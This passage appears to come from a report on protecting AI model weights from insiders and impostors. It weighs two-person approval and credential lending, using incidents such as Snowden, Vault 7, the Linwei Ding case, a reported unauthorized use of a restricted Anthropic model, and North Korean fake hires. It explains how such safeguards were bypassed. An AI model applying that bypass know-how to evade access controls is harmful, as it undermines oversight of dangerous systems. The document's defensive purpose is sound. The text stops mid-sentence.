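A dishonest requester doesn't count as a guard, so the first approver is the first guard and raises the lab's protection from zero to 75%. Even under Sagan's assumption, a second approver adds 9 to 12 points. A third changes the total by between −1 and +3 points. Sagan's model is therefore an argument against long chains of approvers, but not against a single approver. A second approver would reduce protection only if sharing the job made each approver less than 50% effective.

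Bunn noted that there was no public data on how strongly guards affect one another, and suggested collecting some during mock attacks. He also found reasons to side with Sagan, since hiring guards in a hurry can mean weaker background checks and longer shifts make guards tired. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but it doesn't measure how strongly real guards affect one another.

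### The two-person cockpit

Airlines have tried a two-person rule on a large scale. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left the cockpit, a flight attendant would usually come in. EASA also allowed equivalent measures, and told airlines to assess any new risks the rule created.

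Pilots were skeptical of the rule. In February 2016, the European Cockpit Association, which represents them, complained that regulators had responded to an extremely rare event without thoroughly assessing threats and risks (ECA, 2016). EASA surveyed how well the rule worked (*Summary of survey results SIB 2015-04*, 2016) and that July left the decision to each airline. RTÉ reported a spokesman as saying that the question was how well an airline knew its crew and controlled its risks. SWISS was among the airlines that later dropped the rule (50SkyShades, *SWISS two-persons-in-the-cockpit rule to be abolished*).

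In May 2026, EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit at all times, in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026). By then it had years of experience to draw on from European airlines that had kept the rule and from countries that require it, including the US, China and Japan. EASA concluded that any risks the rule had introduced did not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

This counts against the idea that a second person tends to make things worse, but it is weaker evidence that a second person stops sabotage. EASA brought the rule back mainly because a pilot left alone might become incapacitated, and deliberate crashes are so rare that a decade without one would prove little. The bulletin also contains no accident rates for airlines with and without the rule.

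Under EASA's guidance, the second person operates the door, avoids distracting the pilot or touching the controls, and knows when and how to raise the alarm. They need training, and may not sit in a pilot's seat unless they are qualified to. A flight attendant needs more than 12 months' experience with the airline, and senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin in case of an emergency. These conditions address Sagan's concerns fairly directly, because the second person has a specific responsibility and gets very little new power. Labs could define the approver's job similarly, letting them refuse a request to copy the weights without giving them the ability to make a copy.

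An airline can still leave one pilot alone in the cockpit, but it has to document how it achieves an equivalent level of safety and convince its regulator. An auditor could ask the same of a lab that exempts a team from approval.

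## Why staff lend credentials and what followed when they did

A second approver adds no protection if the requester can borrow that approver's login, so designers of these controls need to know how often people lend logins and why. The available studies come from hospitals and ordinary companies, not AI labs. They suggest that people lend logins mostly to help a colleague get work done, and that the access system often creates the need.

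### How common lending is in hospitals

In 2014, Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked Hebrew-speaking medical staff whether anyone had ever given them a colleague's login, for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. They asked about receiving logins because a question about lending them might sound like an accusation. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. The 171 who gave a number had received an average of 4.75 logins, and one had received 25. All 45 residents (doctors training in a specialty) had used somebody else's login, as had 38 of the 66 nurses.

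About 2,500 people saw the survey and only 12% answered, perhaps those already interested in the subject. If nobody else who saw it had ever received a colleague's login, the true share would be 9%. The question covered respondents' whole careers and counted people who had borrowed logins rather than people who had lent them. One senior doctor can lend a login to a whole ward, so the survey doesn't show how likely any particular colleague is to lend theirs. It does show that giving each person a unique account, as Israeli rules required, did not stop people from using each other's.

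The reasons are more useful to a lab than the headline figure. The table shows how many people in each group gave each reason.

| Group | Had no account, though the work required one | Had an account without the permissions the work required |
|---|---|---|
| Interns | 83% | 69% |
| Students | 77% | 56% |
| Staff who were not students | 28% | 25% |
| Nurses | 10% | 15% |

Medical students in Israel may change departments every week, and registering for an account is slow, so they start work before they can log in. At night, when a hospital is short of staff, doctors also give juniors tasks that the juniors' accounts don't permit. Hassidim and colleagues think nurses borrow credentials less because the rules define their duties precisely. The hospital can match nurses' permissions to those duties, and a nurse who faces an unexpected task can pass it to a doctor.

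Summer interns, visiting researchers and contractors at AI labs are in a similar position to medical students. A contractor might start on Monday but not get access until Thursday. Engineers also have to fix failed training runs at 3 a.m. with permissions meant for daytime work. Job titles in AI research are often vague, which makes it harder to match permissions to duties than it is for nurses.

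### Delay, rank and shared accounts

*How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) studied the experiences of 118 people at a multinational company, including what they did when access rules got in their way. It noted that the people who make security decisions often can't see these problems. Bartsch's thesis, *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (2012), described how restrictions can interfere with people's main tasks. It said that staff typically share passwords when they have to get around a restriction to finish their work.

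Time-limited access could lead to more credential sharing, because people must keep requesting it. Suppose that 50 researchers each request access five times a week, and one request in 20 is delayed until it is no longer useful. Someone then has a reason to borrow a login 12 or 13 times a week. If the lab cuts such delays to one request in 200, that falls to about once a week. Faster approvals are therefore a security measure, provided that the approver still reads each request.

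Rank can also affect whether staff lend credentials. A hospital physician interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* imagined a busy doctor taking a phone call about whether a patient could have a certain drug, and telling the caller to "just fix it". This saves the doctor a few minutes, but somebody less qualified may end up placing the order in the doctor's name. A junior engineer may find a manager's request for a login as hard to refuse as a request for approval. Refusing a peer can also be hard, because it can look like an accusation.

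Some systems make sharing the normal way to work. Song et al. (2019) pointed out that most workplace software assumes one person per account, even when the work is collaborative and people depend on each other's access. *How Strong are Passwords Used to Protect Personal Health Information* reported that staff at clinical trial sites often protected all the files on a shared drive with a single password that everyone knew. The file formats allowed only one password per document, so staff could not have individual logins. Many sites had no formal process for changing shared passwords after someone left. A research team that shares one key to a storage account has the same problem, and a former employee may still hold the key.

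### Finding the loans and deciding what to do about them

Asking staff whether they lend credentials is a poor way to measure lending. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* reports that most of the hospital staff interviewed denied sharing logins, but five members of the support team said it happened. A lab could ask its help desk, or ask staff what they have borrowed, as Hassidim and colleagues did.

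Bartsch and Sasse recommend treating password sharing as a sign that something is wrong with the permissions, and making permissions easy to change. That is a reason not to punish every loan, since frightened staff will hide both the loan and the problem behind it. But Hassidim and colleagues worry that lax habits spread, and that people who share logins for good reasons will become freer with patients' information. A sensible compromise is to treat promptly reported loans as fault reports, and to be much stricter about lending an approver's login, because that removes the second person from the approval altogether.

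Hassidim and colleagues also proposed giving every role a one-time override. A junior doctor could take one urgent action with full privileges, and the software would immediately inform a senior doctor or security officer. Instead of secretly borrowing a colleague's login, the junior doctor would use a recorded exception under their own name. In a lab, this would suit restarting a failed job or reading an error log, but not copying the model weights, because a reviewer who objects later can't get the copy back.

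Stronger logins don't remove the motive for sharing credentials. Hassidim and colleagues warn that staff can leave a smart card for a colleague just as they can share a password, and that fingerprint checks may drive people back to paper forms. At a lab, the equivalent might be a private copy of a checkpoint that a researcher keeps to avoid asking for access again. Labs still need stronger logins, but they should fix the delays at the same time.

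### Edward Snowden and a colleague's certificate

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. Users of the agency's internal network proved who they were with a password and a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card. The agency had refused Snowden access to some of the information on that network.

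*Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memo to Congress from the NSA's head of legislative affairs, explains how Snowden got access that the agency had denied him. A civilian employee who knew about the denial let Snowden use the employee's certificate. At Snowden's request, the employee also typed the password at Snowden's computer. Snowden captured it without the employee's knowledge and gained even greater access. According to the memo, the employee did not know that Snowden planned to leak anything.

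The employee probably thought of this as a limited favor, since they typed the password themselves instead of handing it over. Once Snowden had captured the password, he no longer needed their help.

The employee told FBI agents about lending the credentials on June 18, 2013, about two weeks after the first newspaper stories. Bauman doesn't mention any alarm that detected it earlier. The NSA suspended the employee's access to its most sensitive intelligence and revoked their security clearance in November, and the employee resigned in January 2014. A member of the military and another contractor also lost their access, but the memo doesn't specify what they had done.

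Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* noted that Snowden had publicly denied stealing a colleague's password. The memo gives the agency's side and relies on an employee who had strong reason to stress being deceived. But the employee also admitted to knowingly breaking the rules, which was against their own interest. Snowden's denial doesn't contradict that admission, because using a certificate with the owner's consent is not stealing a password.

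A physical key that the owner took away afterwards would have made the captured password useless on its own, but it would not have prevented the original favor. To prevent that, the NSA needed software to detect when one employee's certificate was in use at another person's computer, especially if the agency had just refused that person access. The NSA later introduced a two-person rule for system administrators, which a borrowed login could also defeat.

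### Shared administrator passwords at the CIA

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's internal inquiry, *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden obtained a redacted version of the report from the Justice Department after it became evidence in a court case, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from his office.

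The center's programmers built their tools on a separate development network. The network was accredited and met every agency requirement then in force, but those requirements did not include monitoring user activity. Users shared administrator-level passwords. Most of the sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and old data stayed available indefinitely.

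The task force concluded that a CIA employee had taken the data in spring 2016. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the leak. The public version of the report does not establish that the thief used a shared password. The network had no robust logs, but even good logs might not have identified a thief who used a shared account.

The CIA did not notice the loss for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Even after the announcement, the task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Even the lower figure is larger than a 70-billion-parameter model.

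The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of the tools when newer ones would have been easier to exploit. The judgment is an inference from what WikiLeaks had released by October 2017, but it suggests that restricting access to the most valuable files can help even on a badly run network.

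Individual administrator accounts and a log would have given investigators a name and might have deterred the thief. Compartments and controls on removable drives could have limited what one person could take. The task force also blamed how the agency divided responsibility. Teams had built systems outside the main IT department to work faster, and no single officer had the authority to ensure they were all secure. Reviews of privileged staff focused on the main network and left out privileged users on systems like this one.

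AI labs may have a similar arrangement, in which research teams build and run their own training clusters because the company's ordinary systems are too slow or restrictive. A security team that reviews administrators on the office network but not on the cluster misses the people with the most direct access to the weights. An auditor should ask whether the cluster's rules are adequate, as well as whether the cluster follows them, because the CIA's network complied with all of its rules.

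### Linwei Ding's badge at Google

Google required employees to scan a badge to enter its buildings and to use a second factor to log in to their work accounts. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google's security team would receive an "Impossible Location Signal" if someone's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Google also limited network access for employees who traveled to China.

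Linwei Ding, a software engineer working on Google's AI data centers, was secretly building a startup in China. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models, but did not contain model weights. Ding's job gave access to this kind of information, so Ding did not need anyone else's login to upload the files.

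Later, on December 4, 6 and 8, 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office, which hid the fact that Ding was in China. The Wire China identified the employee as Ding's intern, who testified that Ding had not mentioned raising money for a startup. The intern also said that swiping a colleague's badge was not unusual after Google told staff to return to the office in 2023.

This is an example of a rule that makes lending normal. When a badge counts as proof of attendance, swiping it for a colleague looks like a small favor, and Ding's seniority may have made it harder for an intern to refuse. But the same records were supposed to help Google catch thieves. A lab that wants trustworthy badge data should measure attendance another way.

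The false scans should have made Ding easier to catch, because his badge was scanned in California while his laptop was in China, the mismatch that the location signal was meant to detect. The Wire China reported that Google should have known the laptop's location from its network address but failed to flag the discrepancy. The public accounts don't explain why.

On December 8, the same day the intern scanned Ding's badge in California, Google nearly discovered that Ding was in China. Google had noticed that Ding had uploaded more files on December 2, and an investigator questioned Ding by video. The call took place at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. The investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not appear to be in the office. Ding claimed to have kept the files as a record of work and denied planning to leave Google. Ding then signed a statement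 that all copies were gone, and the investigator closed the case.

About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation to investors in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access, found the earlier uploads in its logs, and watched the camera footage from the building's entrance, which showed the other employee using the badge. The evidence was available on December 8, but nobody had compared it. If the investigator had watched the footage that day, or asked someone to go to Ding's desk, Google would have had a strong reason to keep investigating.

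Google's security staff explained at the trial why they had missed the earlier uploads. The way Ding copied the documents removed information that the monitoring software relied on, and the software recorded about six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded some two billion events over the year of Ding's main uploads, too many for a person to search without a good alert. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official who studies Chinese espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on its insider threat was "horrific".

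Better badge checks could have exposed Ding's absence, but they would not have prevented the original theft. To prevent that, Google needed to restrict who could read the files or how much one person could upload. The defense argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). According to the indictment, however, only employees whose jobs related to the trade secrets could access them. If the defense's figure is right for even some of the documents, requiring a second person's approval would have done little to protect those files, because so many people could already read them.

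Prosecutors also accused Ding of impersonating an approver in a process outside Google. A startup program in China had asked for professional references, and Ding named a Google vice president whom Ding had never met. Prosecutors said the email address given for the vice president was Ding's own, making Ding both applicant and referee. The program could have prevented this by looking up the vice president's contact details itself. Approval systems should likewise never let a requester supply the approver's address.

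On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

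### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Only selected organizations could use it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Most details of the story, which many outlets repeated, come from one person who spoke to Bloomberg and from documentation that Bloomberg saw. Anthropic confirmed much less of the story. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

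| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems | Anthropic |
| There was no evidence that the access had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's core systems | Anthropic |
| The group got in on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly | Bloomberg's source |
| The group used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor | Bloomberg's report |
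| The group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices | Bloomberg's report |
| The group did not use the model for hacking | Bloomberg's source |

Accounts of the contractor's role differ slightly. SiliconANGLE wrote that the group reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for the contractor. The Next Web wrote more cautiously that someone at a contractor appeared to have helped, at least in part. If other members used that person's login, this was credential sharing. The contractor's employee may instead have operated the model for the group, in which case the use was unauthorized even though the login matched the person.

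The group needed to find the model as well as log in. According to Fortune (2026), to find it they relied on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. One supplier's leak therefore helped people misuse another supplier's access. Labs should never rely on an address that outsiders can guess to protect a model.

The group used the model but, as far as the public record shows, did not steal its weights. That made the misuse easier to contain than a theft, because Anthropic could close the account and search its records for other misuse. Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights would not have stopped the group, because it never needed to copy them.

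Anthropic could have required each of the contractor's evaluators to log in under their own name from an approved device, and limited each account to an agreed evaluation. Regular use from an unfamiliar device, or for work unrelated to the evaluation, would then have raised an alert. These measures would not have stopped an authorized evaluator from letting friends watch or suggest questions, but they would have made it much harder for a group to use the model regularly for two weeks.

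The group's reported restraint was lucky. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and a criminal with the same login could have tried to use them without access to the weights. A lab should check who is using such a model as carefully as it checks who can copy it, and should hold its contractors to the same standard.

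## Tying each login to one person and resisting impersonation

A login system checks credentials, which are only indirect evidence of who is using them. That evidence was misleading when an intern swiped Ding's badge and, if the reports are right, when an online group used a contractor's access to Mythos Preview. Better keys and devices make the evidence much more reliable, but they also give attackers more reason to target people, especially those who issue keys, replace lost ones or decide whom to hire.

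### A key that nobody can copy

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's login rules for US government systems, with three levels of assurance. The lowest accepts a password alone. The highest, AAL3, requires a cryptographic key that can't leave its hardware, plus a second factor such as a PIN or fingerprint. AI labs don't have to follow these rules, but AAL3 is a sensible minimum for anyone who can access the model weights or approve a request for them.

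Unlike a password, the secret in a hardware key never crosses the network. When a researcher registers the device, it creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one (the private key), and gives the other (the public key) to the lab's login service. At each login the service sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. An attacker who records a signature can't reuse it, because the next login will use a different number.

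Under WebAuthn, the web standard for such keys, the device also chooses its private key based on the address of the site requesting the login. If a caller sends an employee to a convincing copy of the lab's login page, the device has no key for that address. This protection, called phishing resistance, works even if the employee notices nothing wrong. A six-digit code doesn't provide this protection, because whoever runs the fake page can pass the code on to the real one.

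Passkeys use the same method, but many of them sync through a cloud service that copies the private key to the owner's other devices. Syncing helps people who lose a phone, but it also makes keys easier to share, and AAL3 rules out synced passkeys. Temoshok and colleagues note that some products encourage people to share passkeys as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. A lab's login service can detect keys that are able to sync and refuse them for access to the weights. It can also ask for attestation, a signed statement about the device's maker and features.

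The next step is to tie each login to a managed laptop, meaning one whose settings the lab controls. A chip in the laptop can hold a second key. If the service requires both this key and the person's hardware key, and accepts the hardware key only from that person's laptop, a colleague who borrows the hardware key can't use it on another computer. In the Snowden case, this would have blocked the favor in the form it took, because the employee's certificate would not have worked at Snowden's computer.

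After a login, the browser holds a session secret, usually a cookie, so the researcher doesn't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the cookie, or sits down at the unlocked laptop, can act as the researcher. At AAL3, a session must end within 12 hours and should end after 15 minutes without activity. Some newer systems also tie the session to the device, so a copied cookie doesn't work on another machine.

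Software that acts for a person often uses an access token, which can stay valid long after that person has left. Temoshok and colleagues therefore forbid services to treat a token alone as evidence that its owner is present. Labs should apply this rule strictly to approvals, since researchers' scripts and AI agents may hold such tokens. If a script can send an approval, the lab can't assume that a second person agreed.

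To prevent this, the approver should confirm each approval by touching the key, entering its PIN or using a fingerprint. AAL3 requires an explicit action like this at every login, mainly so that malware can't use a plugged-in key without its owner's knowledge. It doesn't require one for individual approvals, so a lab has to add that rule itself.

### What a willing owner can still do

| Measure | What it stops | What still works |
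|---|---|---|
| Hardware key that can't be copied | Stolen passwords and fake login pages | Lending the key and its PIN |
| Managed laptop | Use of a borrowed key on another machine | Lending the laptop too, or logging in for somebody |
| Short session | Use of an unattended laptop hours later | Misuse before the session ends |
| Touch for each approval | Approval by malware or a script | Touching the key because a colleague asked |
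| Fingerprint for each approval | Use of a borrowed key without its owner | The owner providing the fingerprint as a favor |

The right-hand column mostly concerns people who want to help a colleague. Temoshok and colleagues say that their levels protect against credential theft but not willful sharing, which "very few technical controls" can detect or prevent. If an approver touches the key because a colleague asked, the system receives a valid signature from the approver's own device at the approver's own desk.

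The measures in the table still make lending a login more awkward, because the owner has to be present for each approval or hand over the key, PIN and laptop together. That probably makes lending rarer, and an owner who is present can ask what each approval is for.

The federal rules require an alternative to biometric checks, such as the fingerprint, for people who can't or don't want to use them. On many devices that alternative is a PIN, so a colleague who has borrowed the key and knows the PIN can skip the fingerprint check. For approvers, a lab could instead offer a supervised alternative, such as confirming the approval in front of a member of the security team.

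### Splitting a key among five people

Labs can go further for rare and dangerous operations, such as opening an encrypted backup of the weights, by ensuring that no one person has the key. Threshold cryptography, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL3, does this by splitting the key into n shares. Any k of the shares, called a quorum, can restore the key, but fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

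Suppose the key is the number 7 and the lab wants any three of five people to be able to restore it. The lab takes a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x + 2x², picking the 3 and the 2 at random. It then gives each person one of five points on the curve: (1, 12), (2, 21), (3, 34), (4, 51) and (5, 72).

Three points determine a curve of this kind. The first three people can find where it crosses the axis by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34, which gives 7, and any other three can use a similar formula. Infinitely many of these curves pass through any two points, and they cross the axis at different heights. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic based on remainders, so that two shares don't narrow down the possibilities at all.

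A higher quorum makes the key harder to steal, but it also makes it harder to find enough people when the lab needs the key. Suppose five people each hold a share of the key. One of them is dishonest, each of the other four has a 2% chance of lending their share, and each of the five is unreachable 10% of the time.

| Shares needed, out of 5 | Chance that the dishonest holder can borrow the rest | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
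|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 13 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1 in 430 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 6 million | 41% |

On these invented figures, requiring three of five shares is a good compromise, and the lab can lose two shares without losing the data. The figures assume that the holders act independently, which makes the second column too optimistic for a group of close friends. The lab should also keep the shares on separate hardware, because an attacker could otherwise collect three in a single break-in.

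Someone can also steal the key while the lab is using it. If three people type their shares into one computer, that computer briefly holds the whole key, and whoever controls it can keep a copy. Some systems avoid this by having each holder's device do part of the decryption, so the complete key never exists in one place. Gathering three people takes time with either method, so a quorum suits a backup or a change to the list of approvers better than a researcher's nightly checkpoint copy.

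### Giving people a faster alternative to borrowing

People may lend even a credential that is awkward to share if somebody's work depends on it. Labs therefore need official alternatives to borrowing. The most useful are delegation, in which one person formally lets another act for them, and time-limited access that is granted quickly.

An approver going on vacation might leave a key and PIN with a colleague. With delegation, the approver instead picks a deputy from a list the security team has already cleared, for stated kinds of request and until a stated date. The deputy approves requests with their own key, and the log shows both names. The software should reject a deputy who made the request or who reports to the requester. It should also stop deputies from delegating to someone else, since a requester could otherwise become their own approver through a chain of delegations.

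A team that looks after a training run together doesn't need a shared account either. The lab can attach the permissions to the on-call engineer role, which each engineer can take up under their own name when their shift starts. If somebody needs to run a task through a service account, the system can issue a token that lasts an hour, so nobody learns the account's permanent key.

A lab can make time-limited access faster by screening and training people, and getting their managers' agreement, when they join a project. An engineer who needs access at 3 a.m. then needs only a ticket and a second person's approval. If the assigned approver doesn't answer within ten minutes, the software can pass the request to another approver.

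If 50 researchers each make five requests a week and each approver on shift misses one request in five, a single approver would leave 50 requests a week unanswered. A second approver would reduce that to 10, and a third to 2, though some requests could wait up to half an hour. Because the software chooses each replacement, the requester can't use the delay to get a friend to approve the request.

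Labs should also avoid asking for credentials more often than necessary. Temoshok and colleagues warn that constant prompts encourage workarounds, such as software that stores the PIN and enters it automatically, which defeats the purpose of asking. Labs can reasonably require a touch each time someone gives an approval or copies the weights, but not each time a researcher opens an ordinary file.

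### The calls to Twitter's staff

On July 14, 2020, one or more hackers phoned several Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT help desk. The next day they took over accounts belonging to politicians, celebrities and cryptocurrency firms and used them to ask the public for bitcoin. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates some of those firms, investigated and published its report that October (Cooley, *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*).

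The callers said they were responding to a reported problem, according to a passage quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *NYDFS Issues Report on Twitter Hack*. CyberScoop says the supposed problem was with the VPN, the software that staff used to connect to Twitter's network from home. The story was plausible a few months into the pandemic. The callers then persuaded employees to enter their credentials on a fake VPN login page.

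Four employees did so, according to JD Supra, and the bitcoin fraud cost its victims at least $118,000. The alleged leader was 17. The damage was small for a break-in that reached more than 100 high-profile accounts because of how the hackers chose to use their access.

The hackers got around Twitter's multifactor authentication. A phishing-resistant hardware key would probably have stopped them at the fake page, because it would have had no credential for that address. The regulator criticized Twitter for inadequate access controls and monitoring, and for having no chief information security officer. IT World Canada's *Twitter slammed by U.S. regulator over bitcoin scam* quotes the regulator's finding that Twitter had added no significant safeguards for remote work after March 2020.

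Twitter responded with better multifactor authentication, more security training and a new security chief. The better authentication probably matters most. Training can make each employee better at spotting a false call, but a caller can keep trying other employees. If 20 employees each have a 95% chance of spotting the trick, there is still a 64% chance that at least one falls for it.

An attacker who can't get past a hardware key may instead impersonate an employee to the help desk. After a major break-in at the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that the attackers had used sophisticated impersonation and that a third party was involved. Many companies pay outside firms to run their help desks. If the staff there can reset a login for a convincing caller, the strength of the original key makes no difference,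 so a lab should require an outside help desk to follow the same procedure as its own.

Attackers can also exploit enrolment, the process of adding a new key to an account. Temoshok and colleagues require people to log in before adding a key, at either the account's highest available level or the highest level at which they will use the new key, whichever is lower. To add a key from a second device, the owner transfers a code that works once and expires within 10 minutes. An attacker may try to persuade the owner to read out the code or enter one the attacker supplies, so the system must notify the owner through a separate channel whenever it adds a key.

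### People hired under false identities

All of these controls tie a login to the person who received the key, but they are little use if that person lied about who they are. North Korea runs a large operation in which IT workers take remote jobs under false names to earn money for the country's weapons programs. Some of them also steal data or cryptocurrency.

IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning from several governments, describes how these workers get jobs under false identities. The worker applies with forged documents or with somebody else's. A proxy may attend the interview and even meet the employer in person. The company sends a laptop to an address in a country such as the US, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside many others in a "laptop farm". The worker then controls the laptop from abroad.

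This arrangement can get around most of the measures in the earlier table. The laptop is genuine and connects from the expected country, and an accomplice sitting next to it could touch the hardware key on request. The arrangement can also involve large-scale credential sharing, because IC3 warns that these workers often operate in teams and that the person using an account may change with the time of day.

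The scheme has spread widely. Fortune (2025) reported that the security firm CrowdStrike found North Korean workers had got into more than 320 companies in 12 months, an increase of 220%. In April 2026 a US judge sentenced Kejia Wang, a New Jersey man, to nine years in prison for leading a network that placed workers at more than 100 American companies. Gerut (2026) reported that the network stole the identities of more than 80 Americans. A background check can miss this fraud because it examines the record of the identity's real owner, which may be clean.

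Individual workers apply for so many jobs that they get offers despite a low success rate. TechRadar described a group of 22 people whom the security firm Nisos uncovered after one of them applied to it for a remote job as an AI architect. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the group submitted at least 166,893 applications and got more than 21,645 interviews and 76 job offers. Only about one interview in 285 led to an offer, but the group still averaged more than three offers per member. *Okta warns of North Korean fraud in remote tech hiring* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the login company Okta, in another investigation, linked more than 130 false personas to approaches to over 5,000 organizations.

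AI companies are among the targets:

- Google told reporters in May 2025 that it had seen North Koreans applying for its jobs, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025).
- Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The filing didn't limit the warning to North Korea.
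- Amazon, which develops AI models among much else, has flagged nearly 3,900 job attempts by suspected North Korean operatives. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*, reported that the total had roughly doubled in a year and that applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

These statements cover only the attempts the companies noticed, so they don't show how many applicants went undetected. Amazon's rising total could also partly reflect better detection. Other employers have admitted to hiring such workers. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one, and Axios mentions a cryptocurrency startup that had North Korean workers on its payroll for almost two years.

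Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarizes. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees can't enter. A closed building is an obstacle to a worker who has never been to the country, if the lab's sensitive work can only be done inside it.

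IC3 recommends in-person interviews and strict checks of identity documents. A proxy may attend the interview, so a lab should also check that the same person appears each time, for example by comparing a photograph taken at the interview with the person who arrives on the first day. Anyone who will work with the weights should collect their laptop and first hardware key at an office and never receive them by mail. The lab can also block unapproved remote-control software on its laptops, which would make a laptop farm much harder to run.

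A new account should start with very little access. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Material Security found suspected North Korean workers who had reached onboarding at companies where any new account could open sensitive files. Even if a lab uncovers a false identity within a week, the impostor could already have copied everything the account can read.

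Attackers also impersonate employers. In November 2025 CNN reported on a fake job portal, apparently the work of North Korean hackers, that posed as Anthropic and other companies to target their applicants. Kinion, whose team discovered the portal, didn't know of any victims, but pointed out that applicants are less likely to report something suspicious if they don't want their current employer to know they are looking for a job. A lab should make clear that staff can report such an approach without explaining why they were applying.

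### Cloned voices and faces

Help-desk staff and interviewers often rely on a familiar voice or face, but software can now imitate both. Fortune reports that CrowdStrike found North Korean operatives searching for face-swapping apps and paying for deepfake services, which generate false video or audio of a person. IC3 lists video that looks manipulated or artificially generated among the warning signs for employers. These reports show that attackers use the technology, but not how often it fools a trained interviewer, partly because nobody can count the fakes that went unnoticed.

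In the federal login rules, Temoshok and colleagues ban voice comparison. They allow face recognition only with a physical device such as a hardware key, and only if the software checks for fakes such as masks and photographs. They point out that a face isn't a secret, because anyone can photograph it.

A determined impostor has a substantial chance of fooling even a good face check. Under the rules, a system should accept fewer than 7 in 100 attempts with a fake, and may allow 10 failed attempts before delaying further ones. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an impostor would get in within 10 attempts about half the time. Repeated attempts with the same fake probably aren't independent, so the real figure may well be lower. Still, this risk explains why the rules never allow a face check on its own.

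An attacker can also bypass the camera and feed generated video directly into the software. The rules recommend verifying the camera and device to make this easier to detect, but a help-desk worker on an ordinary video call usually can't. Labs should therefore tell help-desk staff not to give a caller a new key just because they recognize the person, even if it appears to be a close colleague.

### Replacing a lost key

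Account recovery is often the easiest way around a strong login. For most AAL3 accounts, the federal minimum set out by Temoshok and colleagues allows recovery with two codes that arrive by different methods. For example, the owner might receive one by text message while a trusted associate receives the other by email. Someone who intercepted both codes could replace the owner's hardware key, even though they couldn't have copied it. The rules require a biometric comparison for recovery only if the owner originally went through the strictest identity check, which is done in person.

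A lab can close the gap with a stricter procedure for anyone who can reach the weights or approve requests:

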